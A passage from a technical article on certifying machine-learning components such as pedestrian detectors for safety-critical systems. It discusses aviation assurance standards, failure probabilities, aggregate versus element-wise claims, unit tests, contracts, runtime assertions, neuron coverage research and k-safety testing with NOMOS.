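# Certifying machine-learning components in safety-relevant software when tests of single outputs are not enough

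## Certification, learned components and four kinds of claim

To certify safety-relevant software, an authority such as an aviation regulator decides whether a program is safe enough to use where its failure could injure people. Authorities designed this process for programs that engineers write line by line from stated requirements. A machine-learning component that detects pedestrians in camera images instead learns its behaviour from example images. Nobody can write a rule that determines the right answer for every image, and the developers expect the component to get some wrong. When ordinary software fails a test, there is a defect to fix, but a pedestrian missed in one test image may be among the errors the developers had already allowed for. Deciding whether the component is safe enough therefore depends on exactly what the developers claim about it and what kind of evidence could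 support or refute that claim.

### Requirements, traceability and rigour

In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) says that all certification involves scrutinizing an argument made up of claims about safety, evidence about the product or how people built it, and reasoning that connects them. A developer who writes this argument out for a particular system produces a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Alternatively, an industry agrees on a standard that lists the evidence each applicant must supply. The committee that drew up the list then leaves its argument for why that evidence suffices mostly unwritten.

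Aviation software mostly follows the DO-178C standard. The European regulator, EASA, accepts it in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, but applicants may propose another method if it gives an equivalent level of software safety.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) sets out a sequence that starts with hazards. Engineers identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how harmful it would be, choose safeguards and write safety requirements, and only then design and test. The severity of a failure determines how much assurance work the software needs. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA, the US aviation regulator, grades failure conditions from minor (a slight increase in crew workload, for example) to catastrophic (multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane).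 Each grade has a tolerable probability and a corresponding software level. The objectives in the last column are the planning, review, testing and documentation tasks that developers must complete. Rushby's counts refer to DO-178B, the 1992 edition.

| Severity of failure | Tolerable probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) | Software level | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 66 |
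| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 65 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 57 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 28 |

Rushby reconstructs the strictest figure with simple arithmetic. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, the probability of each condition must be no more than about 10⁻⁹ per hour so that no such failure is expected in the life of the fleet.

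Certification under DO-178C also relies on traceability. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) explain in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* that developers must link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that check that code, and the results of those tests. Because the links work in both directions, developers can use them to find functions that are required but missing, as well as code that meets no requirement and should not be on the aircraft.

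At Level A, developers must also derive tests from the requirements and then measure how thoroughly those tests exercise the branches of the code. Rushby points out that, besides making testing thorough, this forces people to write requirements nearly as detailed as the code and exposes code that no test can reach. Little of this carries over to a neural network, because its code is mostly regular arithmetic and its behaviour comes from the learned numbers.

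### Rigour in place of a failure probability

The table pairs a failure rate with an amount of work, though the connection between them is not obvious. For hardware, engineers estimate how often parts break and combine the rates, but they do not do this for software. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) notes that the prevailing guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and concentrate on process rigour, meaning disciplined work to find and correct development errors. The FAA's definitions make the same distinction. A failure is an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended, while an error is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, which may cause failures but does not count as one. An error is in the program from the start, and the remedy is to find and remove it.

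Why should more evidence of correctness mean fewer failures? Rushby, drawing on earlier work by reliability researchers, answers with the idea of possible perfection. Software is perfect if it will never suffer a safety failure, however long it runs. Nobody can be sure that a program is perfect, but more rigour can justify more confidence that it is. Write $P_{np}$ for the probability that the software is not perfect, and $P_{f|np}$ for the probability that it fails on a randomly selected demand if it is not. In simplified form,

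$$P(\text{software fails}) \le P_{np} \times P_{f|np}.$$

Aviation regulators in effect set $P_{f|np}$ to 1 and rely on rigour to make $P_{np}$ small. Nuclear regulators assume the software is imperfect, setting $P_{np}$ to 1, and call for extensive random testing to show that $P_{f|np}$ is typically below 10⁻³. Rushby doubts that rigour alone makes $P_{np}$ as small as the aviation approach implies. From the incident record, he guesses that recent aircraft software may fail at around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse, and that Level A work may deliver a $P_{np}$ of only about 10⁻⁴, while massive system testing, for which developers take no formal credit, provides the rest of the reliability.

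Developers of a trained pedestrian detector have no such choice. They already know that it is imperfect, so $P_{np}$ is 1, and the case for its safety has to rest on how often it fails and on what the rest of the system does when it fails. A disciplined process still matters because it helps prevent mistakes in the data, code and tests, but it cannot establish the failure rate. Pai therefore expects regulators to require both an assurance level and a numerical safety objective for learned components, and Durand and colleagues base their proposal on the same two elements.

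### When behaviour comes from data

A machine-learning component is a part of a larger system that consists of a trained model and the pre-processing and post-processing needed to use it. The model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as an image, and returns an output $f(x)$, such as a set of boxes around pedestrians. Training sets the numerical parameters of $f$ so that its outputs fit a collection of examples.

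Durand and colleagues give three reasons why the code of a machine-learning model cannot be traced to requirements in the usual way. First, a model may have millions of parameters, and different subsets of them come into play for different inputs, so nobody can trace the effect of any single one. Second, the parameters come from data, whereas those of a conventional controller come from physics or a requirement, so an engineer would have to trace them by mapping the training data to the requirements. Third, the intermediate layers of some models build representations that people cannot interpret, so inspecting the layers does not reveal which requirement they serve.

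The difficulty starts with the specification, before any code is written. *Model Quality 1*, Kaestner's lecture on machine learning for software engineers, contrasts a function that computes tax deductions with one that detects cancer in a scan. The tax code determines every correct deduction, so a single wrong result is a bug. For the scan there are examples and expert opinions but no rule that gives the answer for any image, which is why machine learning is used. Testers call the source of correct outputs the oracle. The statute is the oracle for tax deductions, but pedestrian detection usually relies on a person who has drawn boxes on photographs. That kind of oracle is expensive, covers only annotated images, and is sometimes mistaken.

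The National Academies conclude that a learned component has training examples instead of a written specification, and that these examples are always an incomplete specification because nobody can collect every possible input. This is a serious problem, judging by experience in aviation, where Rushby reports that essentially all flight software failures come from flawed requirements and none from programming errors.

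Developers can still describe the conditions in which the component is meant to work, known as its operational design domain (ODD), such as particular streets, in daylight and at dusk, in rain but not in snow. The operational profile describes how often each condition or input occurs in actual use. Durand and colleagues ask applicants for both in one exhaustive list of conditions with their expected proportions. The distinction matters because two cities within the same ODD can have very different amounts of fog.

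### How a fixed model can have a failure probability

A model that stops learning before it enters service is deterministic, meaning it always returns the same output for exactly the same input. If it misses the pedestrian in a certain image once, it will miss the pedestrian in that image every time. It may therefore seem odd to speak of the model's probability of failure.

Chance enters through the inputs. Nobody knows which image the camera will deliver next, but some images are more likely than others. Let $\Pr_X(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ under the operational profile, and let $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ equal 1 if the model gets $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Pai then defines the failure probability as

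$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x).$$

In words, it is the total probability of all the inputs on which the model is wrong. Pai uses the definition to derive requirements for a runway-sign detector. Pai also shows that, for a classifier with two outputs, this probability equals what the machine-learning literature calls generalization error, when each wrong answer has a loss of 1 and each right answer a loss of 0.

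A failure probability applies to a particular model and profile, so the same detector has different failure probabilities in Lisbon and Bergen. Its failures also need not be independent. Successive frames from a moving car are nearly alike, and a model that misses a pedestrian in one frame may well miss the same person in the next, so a thousand frames of one street corner are much weaker evidence than a thousand frames from different corners.

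### Four kinds of claim

Computer scientists drew a related distinction when they tried to define security. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, model a system as the set of all its possible executions. Some requirements apply to each execution separately, such as a ban on writing to the network after reading a file. Other requirements relate executions to each other. Noninterference, for example, requires that the commands of users with secret clearance have no effect on what other users observe, so whether one execution is acceptable depends on what happens in another. A limit on mean response time depends on all executions together, since a slow one may be harmless if the rest are fast. For a learned component, an execution is one input with its output, and claims about the component fall into four kinds.

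An element-wise claim is a condition on one input and its output:

$$\varphi(x, f(x)).$$

"Element-wise" is a plain description here, not an established term. For the pedestrian detector, the condition might be that every box lies inside the image, which a program can check without knowing where the pedestrians are. It might instead be that the detector finds the person an annotator marked in photograph 212, which requires an oracle to check. A single failed check is a counterexample to the claim, but passing the check on photograph 212 establishes nothing about photograph 213.

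Relational claims compare the outputs for two or more inputs:

$$\psi\big(x_1, x_2, f(x_1), f(x_2)\big).$$

If $x_2$ is the mirror image of $x_1$, the detector should report the same pedestrians in mirrored positions. One pair that violates this relation refutes the claim that it always holds, and the tester does not need to know how many pedestrians there were. But the violation alone does not show which of the two outputs is wrong. A detector can also satisfy the relation and still be wrong, for example by missing the same pedestrian in both images.

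A region-wide claim covers every input in a defined region $R$:

$$\varphi(x, f(x)) \quad \text{for all } x \in R.$$

Suppose a photograph shows one pedestrian, and let $R$ be the set of images in which each pixel's brightness differs from the photograph's by at most a small amount. The claim is that the detector finds the pedestrian in every image in $R$, so a single miss makes the claim false. An element-wise check has the same condition, but $R$ normally contains far more images than anyone could run. Testing can therefore refute the claim, but establishing it requires a proof.

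An aggregate claim puts a limit on a quantity computed over many inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] \le \tau.$$

Here $y$ is the correct output, $P$ describes how inputs and correct outputs occur in operation, the loss $\ell$ measures how bad it is to answer $f(x)$ when $y$ is right, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average. With a loss of 1 for each miss and a limit $\tau$ of 0.02, the claim is that in actual use the detector misses the pedestrian in at most 2 per cent of the images that contain one. A single miss does not refute this claim. In a test on 10,000 such images, 200 misses would be within the limit, and even 201 could be due to an unlucky sample. One error could refute the claim only if that single input made up more than 2 per cent of operation, and camera images do not repeat that often.

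Safety targets for aircraft take this last form. The FAA defines the average probability of a failure condition per flight hour as the number of occurrences predicted over the whole life of all airplanes of a type, divided by their total operating hours. A developer who wants to connect a detector to such a target will need an aggregate claim, whatever other evidence they have.

### Evaluation without averaging

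Evaluation is non-aggregative if it reports on particular cases, relations or worst cases without averaging over them. This too is a descriptive word, not an established technical term. Element-wise, relational and region-wide claims all suit non-aggregative evaluation, but whether an evaluation is non-aggregative depends on how people report the results. For example, a list of the mirrored pairs on which the detector gives inconsistent outputs is non-aggregative, while "97 per cent of mirrored pairs agree" is an average over pairs.

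Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) argue for looking beyond averages in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*. They observe that each image in a test set could serve as an individual test, but testers usually combine all the results into one accuracy figure and seldom check which images failed or whether the failures share a pattern. The figure also treats all contexts and errors alike. An evaluation of a stop-sign detector ignores whether there are pedestrians or cyclists in the picture, and misidentifying a can in the street counts as much as misidentifying a person. An aggregate claim can partly address this by using a loss that is higher for more serious errors, but only for the distinctions someone thought to include in the loss.

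A common compromise is to report the error rate separately for each situation, such as fog at dawn. This is very useful, but each result is still an average, only a smaller one. If $\Pr(s)$ is the share of situation $s$ in operation and $r_s$ the error rate within it, the overall rate is

$$r = \sum_s \Pr(s)\, r_s.$$

Suppose fog at dawn accounts for 1 per cent of the pedestrian images, and the detector misses 20 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. The overall miss rate is 1.19 per cent, which is under the limit of 2 per cent. Calculating a separate miss rate for fog at dawn reveals the problem there, but it doesn't reveal a failure confined to people in grey coats in fog, because the 20 per cent is also an average.

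### What strains a one-time average

An authority that approves the detector because of its 1.19 per cent miss rate is relying on a figure that holds only while operating conditions stay the same. If the operator moves to a coastal city and fog at dawn grows from 1 to 10 per cent of operation, the miss rate rises to 2.9 per cent and exceeds the limit, although the model has not changed. This is an example of drift, a change after approval in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Pai therefore ties the failure probability to the period over which the input distribution is expected to stay stable. The National Academies describe the same problem in medicine, where developers train an imaging system on the patients of a university hospital and another hospital then uses it on a very different mix of people.

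Maintenance by retraining produces a new function $f$, which the old measurement does not describe. The National Academies argue that a system in an open world, where new kinds of vehicle or object keep appearing, needs a continuing loop of data collection and retraining. Even if a fresh measurement gives the same result, the new version may fail on different cases. Two versions that each miss 1.19 per cent of pedestrians may miss entirely different ones, and the rest of the system may have come to depend on cases that the old version handled correctly.

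Even on the day of approval, an average miss rate can hide poor performance on edge cases, the rare or extreme inputs on which the component may fail. A situation that makes up one millionth of operation, say a person lying in the road under a low sun, can add at most one millionth to the miss rate, so the average is almost the same whether the detector always detects that person or never does. Ordinary training makes the problem worse because it minimises average loss and so, as the National Academies point out, tends to improve accuracy on common cases while increasing errors on rare ones.

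## What unit tests, type contracts and assertions can show

Element-wise checks, which pass or fail on one input and its output, are the easiest evidence to gather about a learned component. Developers of ordinary software write them every day and run them automatically after each change. They also work for a pedestrian detector, but they mostly catch faults in the code around the model and a few recognisable kinds of wrong output.

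Suppose the detector is a function, `detect`, that takes a colour image 640 pixels wide and 480 pixels high. It returns a list of boxes, each with four edges and a score between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence that the box contains a pedestrian.

### Unit tests

A unit test runs a small part of a program on a fixed input and compares the result with an answer the tester already knows. Here the answer comes from an annotator who drew a box around the person in photograph 212:

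```
image = load("photograph_212.png")
boxes = detect(image)
assert some box in boxes overlaps ANNOTATED_BOX by at least 0.5
```

Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The test will probably fail if someone loads the wrong file of model parameters, swaps the red and blue channels, or returns coordinates for a shrunken copy of the image.

Unit tests are much stronger for the ordinary code around the model, where exact answers exist. If the pre-processing halves the image, the post-processing must move a left edge at pixel 100 to pixel 200, and any other result is a bug. For the model, Kaestner suggests in *Model Quality 2* that the closest equivalent is a small set of inputs that must work, such as "call mom" for a voice assistant, on which developers expect very high accuracy.

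### Type and range contracts

A contract states what must be true before a function runs (the preconditions) and what must be true when it returns (the postconditions):

```
require image has shape 480 x 640 x 3
require every pixel value is between 0 and 255
boxes = detect(image)
ensure for every box in boxes:
    0 <= left < right  <= 640
    0 <= top  < bottom <= 480
    0 <= score <= 1
```

The preconditions catch an array of the wrong shape, such as a greyscale image with one channel instead of three. The postconditions catch impossible boxes, such as one that extends outside the image. Since neither needs an oracle, the program can check them on every frame in service. But an empty list has no boxes to violate the postconditions, so a detector that never reports anyone satisfies this contract on every image.

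A contract could include a partial specification of "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki (2018) propose such specifications in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, which deals with ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. A necessary condition is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall. A sufficient condition is that the object has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, and is standing. Someone in a wheelchair does not meet the sufficient condition but is still a pedestrian.

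Necessary and sufficient conditions catch opposite errors. If the detector reports a pedestrian 12 feet tall, the detection violates the necessary condition and is false. If it reports nothing where the sufficient condition holds, it has missed a pedestrian. A program can check height fairly easily if it knows how far away the object is. To check the sufficient condition, it would first have to recognise legs, arms and heads, which are as hard to specify as pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki call this a grounding problem. Contracts against false detections are therefore easier to write than contracts against misses, which are usually more dangerous.

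### Contracts that hold with a probability

Data can also have the right type and still be unsuitable for the model. *MLGuard* (Wong, Barnett and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that detects epileptic seizures in recordings of the brain's electrical activity. A recording made with different electrode positions may have the right dimensions, and the model will return a result, but nobody should trust it. The same may be true of a child's recording if the model learned only from adults.

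The proposed contract includes conditions that software can check only probabilistically. In the sample contract, a precondition requires incoming recordings to resemble the training data. A second trained model estimates whether they do, and the system logs a warning if that model's confidence in a violation reaches 0.95. The contract also has ordinary conditions, which require the recording to match a specified format and the output probabilities to sum to one. If either is violated, the program raises an exception. The developer chooses each condition and the response to its violation.

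For the pedestrian detector, a similar precondition might flag snow if the training images contained none. But the model that flags images is itself learned, so it will miss some unfamiliar images and flag some familiar ones. Its threshold also does not give the probability that the detector's output is correct, because the detector can fail on images that closely resemble its training data. Wong and colleagues present MLGuard as a plan, with experiments and industry case studies still to come, and say it offers no formal guarantee of safety.

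### Behavioural tests

Behavioural tests check one ability that the component should have. Kaestner teaches the idea through CheckList, a method for testing language models that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues published in 2020. For example, a program that classifies opinions as positive or negative should be able to handle negation. A tester can write a template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing, and use it to generate many sentences that the program should classify as negative, such as "I don't love the food". Testers can also alter existing inputs, select suitable ones from a larger collection, or ask people to create new ones, for instance by photographing objects against unusual backgrounds.

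For the pedestrian detector, one such ability is detecting people in wheelchairs:

```
missed = 0
for each (image, person) in 200 annotated wheelchair photographs:
    if no box in detect(image) overlaps person by at least 0.5:
        missed = missed + 1
assert missed <= 6
```

A detector that has learned a shortcut, such as relying on an upright outline, may do very well on ordinary street photographs, where most pedestrians are standing. Kaestner notes that when the test data come from the same source as the training data, such a model can be indistinguishable from one that has learned the intended concept. A behavioural test can expose the shortcut, but only if the testers thought to include pedestrians in wheelchairs.

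Each comparison is element-wise, but the limit of 6 misses makes the verdict a small aggregate over chosen cases. Kaestner recommends aggregating results because a single violation usually means little for a learned model. Rostamzadeh and colleagues still count behavioural tests as a form of unit testing, since the tester designs them around a particular failure. Some of these tests check a relational property by comparing outputs before and after a change to the input, such as a typing error.

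### Assertions while the system is running

Assertions can also run in service, where there is no annotator. In video, a pedestrian who disappears for one frame and then returns is suspicious:

```
for each new frame t:
    for each box in frame t-2 with a matching box in frame t:
        if frame t-1 has no matching box:
            report flicker
```

Strictly speaking, this check is relational because it compares outputs for different frames, but developers can treat it as element-wise by taking the three-frame clip as a single input. It catches a flickering detection, though one frame late, but not a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every frame. It may also raise a false alarm when someone walks behind a lamp post.

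In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) developed assertions for models that work with road video, television news, autonomous vehicles and heart recordings. Their assertions are functions of a model's inputs and outputs that return a severity score, with 0 meaning no alarm. Each of the six they evaluated took at most 60 lines of code. They sampled 50 alarms from each assertion and checked them by hand to measure precision, the share of alarms that point to a real error.

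| Assertion | What triggers it | Alarms with a wrong model output |
|---|---|---|
| News | A face changes identity, gender or hair colour within a scene | 100% |
| ECG | The heart-rhythm class changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 100% |
| Flicker | An object briefly disappears from the video | 96% |
| Appear | An object is present only briefly | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
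| Agree | Boxes from the camera and the lidar (a laser scanner) do not match | 98% |

These are good results for such short programs, and the assertions also caught errors that the model made with high confidence. In the road video, some wrong boxes were at the 94th percentile of confidence, so a monitor that flagged only uncertain outputs would have missed them.

However, precision does not measure the share of errors that raise no alarm, and Kang and colleagues did not estimate it. Their example code for sensor agreement shows how an error can go undetected. The code checks only the lidar boxes and counts those that overlap no camera box, so it does not count a pedestrian whom the lidar misses, even if the camera detects that pedestrian.

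Assertions are more clearly useful for finding and correcting repeated errors. Kang and colleagues retrained the road-video model on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had triggered the flicker assertion. Their software generated the corrections automatically, for example by inferring a missing box from neighbouring frames. The model's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for object detectors, rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without new human labels. In a vehicle, an alarm could also trigger a safe response. Salay and Czarnecki describe a monitor that disables the function and moves the system to a safe state when an output violates a partial specification.

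### What developers actually test

Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, examined the tests in 11 open-source projects. They started with almost 30,000 GitHub repositories and selected popular, maintained projects that contained at least one trained model and several test files. One was Apollo, an autonomous driving platform with 28 models. The researchers then read and classified a random sample of 1,588 test cases.

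Assertion-based tests made up 24.85 per cent on average. These include tests that accept a result within a small tolerance of the expected value, which made up 17.11 per cent. Negative tests, which check that the program handles invalid input properly, made up 24.52 per cent, and checks that values lie in a certain range made up 9.24 per cent. Only 0.48 per cent concerned the threshold that turns a model's score into a decision, such as the minimum score at which Apollo accepts a box. The categories overlap because one test can use several strategies.

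Tolerances in these tests mostly allow for rounding and randomness in the computation, and don't allow for a model that is wrong on some inputs. Many of the tests also check conventional code. Two of the published examples from Apollo check the evaluation of a polynomial and the removal of outdated radar objects, neither of which involves a trained model's predictions.

Openja and colleagues found tests for 17 properties, but more than half of the tests addressed the most common fifth of those properties, including correctness and consistency. Tests of uncertainty made up about 2 per cent of tests in the computer-vision projects, and most projects had none. Only three projects had regression tests, which check that a change has not damaged existing behaviour. One of these, NuPIC, runs a benchmark after every change and fails the change if prediction accuracy falls below set thresholds, which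 is close to an aggregate check. Popular open-source projects may test differently from suppliers who must satisfy a regulator, and the study counted tests without measuring how many faults they find. Still, it gives little reason to assume that a large test suite provides much evidence about a model's error rate.

### Why passed tests do not add up to a safety claim

Even if the detector passes 5,000 unit tests, satisfies its contract on every frame and triggers no assertion for a week, nobody can calculate from these results how often it misses a pedestrian.

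Testers choose cases that are likely to expose bugs, which makes the pass rate useless as an estimate of performance in service. Kaestner's example is a function that returns the next date, for which a tester would try the ends of months and leap years instead of drawing dates at random. This is sensible because the 29th of February is about one date in 1,461, so a hundred random dates would miss it 93 per cent of the time. But such a choice of cases can distort a measured failure rate. The detector that missed 20 per cent of pedestrians in fog at dawn and 1 per cent elsewhere had a miss rate of 1.19 per cent in operation. Its expected miss rate would be 10.5 per cent on a suite in which half the images show fog at dawn, and 1 per cent on a suite with none. Testers can estimate the rate in operation only by sampling according to the operational profile.

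Repairing failures distorts the pass rate further. If developers retrain the component until the suite passes and only then release it, every release has a pass rate of 100 per cent, regardless of how it performs on the road.

Testers of ordinary software also choose which cases to run, but they can often argue that a result for one input holds for many others. If a function returns the next day's date, 14 and 15 July take the same path through it, and testers can see from the code that it adds one to the day in both cases. They cannot argue this way about a neural network, because a correct result on one image does not guarantee a correct result on a nearly identical one. An attacker can often make a well-trained network misclassify an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice.

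More tests would help if somebody could supply the right answers, but annotation is expensive and the other options Kaestner lists cannot replace it. Developers can compare the program with a correct reference implementation, but a learned task usually has none. They can look for crashes, which are seldom the main concern with a model. They can also check partial conditions like those in the contract and the flicker assertion, but an output can satisfy these and still be wrong.

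Salay and Czarnecki interpret ISO 26262 as treating every test-set failure as serious, at every level of risk, because developers can eliminate software errors on inputs they already know about. But a trained model normally fails on part of its test set. If developers allow no failures, they will be tempted to remove hard images from the suite or fit the model to them. If they allow some, they must decide how many and justify the limit by what the failures could do to people. This limit is an aggregate claim about many inputs, so developers who test outputs one at a time must still decide how well the model has to perform overall.

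### Statement coverage and neuron coverage

Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that run in at least one test. For example, a division function might return 0 if the numerator is 0, −1 if the denominator is 0, and the quotient otherwise. Covering all three return statements takes three tests, and a suite that never tries a zero denominator misses the one that returns −1. Statement coverage is a simpler relative of the branch measurements for Level A aviation software, and ISO 26262 also calls for measurements of this kind.

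For a neural network the measure is almost empty. A typical layer computes

$$h = \max(0, Wx + b),$$

where $x$ is the layer's input and $W$ and $b$ hold numbers that the model learned in training. The program carries out the same multiplications and additions for a crowded street as for a blank wall. One image can therefore execute every statement in the network's code, while almost all of the model's behaviour remains untested. Only conventional code around it, such as post-processing that branches on the number of boxes, still needs several tests.

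Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a replacement in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neuron is one of the units that make up a layer, and it counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold $t$ on at least one test. If $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ the set of tests, and $\text{out}(n, x)$ the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 within its layer, then

$$\text{coverage}(T, t) = \frac{\left|\{\,n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\,\}\right|}{|N|}.$$

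Neuron coverage can at least distinguish one test suite from another. In *DeepXplore*, all 10,000 test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, covered only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of the neurons in three networks. Pei and colleagues also generated tests by altering images to activate more neurons and to make several similarly trained networks disagree. When networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the method exposes errors without being given the correct answers.

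Neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) give the example of a six-neuron network in which a single input covers 67 per cent of the neurons at a threshold of 0 and 17 per cent at 0.75. Coverage also doesn't measure whether outputs are correct, so a test suite could cover every neuron while the model got every answer wrong.

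### Does higher neuron coverage find more faults?

The case for neuron coverage relies on an analogy with statement coverage. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) states that a test suite is more likely to find a problem in code when it covers more statements, and that neuron activity should play the same role for a network. Statement coverage helps because a bug in a statement that never runs cannot affect any test result. But a neuron takes part in the calculation for every input, even when its output is 0, and its effect depends on all the other neurons. Activating it once therefore reveals little about the combinations in which it might contribute to an error.

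Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the analogy with eight networks, six for recognising images and two for steering a car. They modified two standard algorithms that fool a network by making small changes to images, adding a term that rewards more varied neuron activity. By varying the settings, they generated 2,095 test suites containing over 200,000 images. They counted each image that fooled the network as a defect found, and measured how coverage correlated with the share of such images and with how natural the images looked.

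In an experiment on images that an algorithm generated to raise neuron coverage, only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and defects, while 33 showed a negative one. For the correlation between coverage and naturalness, 1 result was strongly positive and 44 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to push the networks' predictions towards particular classes. The experiment counted successful attacks as defects, not errors on ordinary photographs. It is therefore strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target for generating tests, but weaker evidence about measuring the coverage of an existing suite of road images.

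*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had already reported a weak relationship between coverage and robustness. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the faults found in the earlier successes probably came from searching for inputs that fool the network, and that the high coverage was incidental.

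Defenders of neuron coverage can reply that ordinary code coverage has a similar weakness. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite research that found no reliable link between code coverage and defect detection, although engineers still use code coverage widely, and they do not call neuron coverage useless. On this view, a coverage report can help people notice what their tests have left out even if it does not predict failures. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents DNNCov, a tool that reports several such measures so that developers can inspect and compare test suites. Salay and Czarnecki also see a place for neuron coverage under ISO 26262, but they require any tests added to increase it to meet the same data requirements as the other tests. The result on naturalness suggests that automatically generated images will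 often fail to meet those requirements.

### Newer coverage measures

Another reply is that neuron coverage is merely too crude. One refinement divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions, and reports that its measure helps to assess how much a test set's inputs differ in meaning.

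In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed a coverage measure called Neural Coverage (NLC). They listed eight requirements for a good measure, including that it use the neurons' continuous outputs, account for correlations between neurons, and need no hand-picked threshold. NLC meets them by calculating how widely the outputs in each layer vary and how they vary together. It outperformed earlier measures in its developers' experiments.

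Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that NLC lacks properties that any coverage measure needs. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from a neuron, the variance, which NLC uses to measure coverage, is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the larger test suite has less coverage. Yuan and colleagues had proposed ignoring tests that lower the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Starting with +10 and −10 gives 100, because the measure ignores the other two tests, whereas starting with +5 and −5 gives 62.5. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that the order of the tests could reduce NLC by up to 10.42 per cent.

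NLC also has no maximum, so developers cannot convert it into a percentage or use it to decide when they have tested enough. Kim and colleagues also question the evidence that NLC outperforms other measures, because the experiments assumed that a more diverse test suite must have higher coverage. The original neuron coverage avoids the problems with order and added tests because a neuron that one test has covered stays covered, but this depends on the threshold that Yuan and colleagues wanted to remove.

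## Properties of related inputs and proofs over whole regions

Coverage measures describe which parts of a network the tests exercise, but not whether the outputs are right. To check outputs without an annotator for every input, developers can test whether the outputs for related inputs have the expected relationship, or prove that the outputs meet a condition for every input in a region.

### Requirements on two or more executions

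Suppose a bank uses a trained model to approve or refuse loans. The bank cannot write down the right decision for every applicant, but it can require that if the model refuses someone, it also refuses the same person on a lower income. If the model refuses an applicant who earns 30,000 euros and approves an otherwise identical application with an income of 24,000, the bank can tell that at least one of the decisions is wrong without knowing whether the applicant would repay. Everything except income has to stay the same, because someone with a lower income and much smaller debts might reasonably get the loan.

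This is a 2-safety property, since it takes two executions of the model to show a violation. More generally, a k-safety property is a requirement on $k$ executions. For all inputs $x_1, \dots, x_k$,

$$\text{pre}(x_1,\dots,x_k) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{post}\big(x_1,\dots,x_k,\,f(x_1),\dots,f(x_k)\big).$$

The precondition describes how the inputs are related, for example that $x_2$ is $x_1$ with a lower income, and the postcondition describes how their outputs must compare. When $k = 1$, the property is an element-wise condition that must hold for every input, such as "refuse anyone with no income".

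Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, use the loan example to introduce NOMOS, a language for writing such properties. A NOMOS specification consists of preconditions, ordinary Python code that runs the model, and postconditions. In simplified form, the loan property would be:

```
person = random applicant from the test set
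poorer = copy of person with income reduced by a random amount
require poorer.income >= 0
first  = decide(person)
second = decide(poorer)
ensure if first is "refuse" then second is "refuse"
```

The loan property is a case of monotonicity, which means that raising one input may move the output in only one direction. Many relational properties are not monotonicity properties. For example, one property in the study requires a model that recognises a blurred picture of a handwritten digit to also recognise the sharp original. Sharpness is not an input to the model, and blurring may change almost every pixel.

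Checking some properties requires comparing many executions. In a computer game, a trained policy lands a spacecraft on the Moon by firing engines that respond partly at random. Lowering the ground gives the policy more time, so it should land at least as often. The test runs ten games from the original starting position and ten from the easier one, with the same ten random seeds, and compares the number of landings. Because the property relates twenty executions, it is called a 20-safety property.

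### Generating the tests

NOMOS translates each specification into a test program that picks a random input, usually from the model's test set, and transforms it as specified. If the result violates the precondition, the program tries again. Otherwise it runs the model and checks the postcondition, recording each violation once. Testers call this metamorphic testing and also use it on conventional software. For example, a database query with looser conditions should return at least as many results as the original.

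Christakis and colleagues wrote 32 properties for nine models trained on seven datasets. They ran 5,000 tests of each property on each model it applied to, repeated this with ten random seeds, and found violations of 26 properties.

| Task | Example of a property | Violated properties |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | More felonies should not lower the predicted risk | Neural network 7 of 12, decision tree 6 of 12 |
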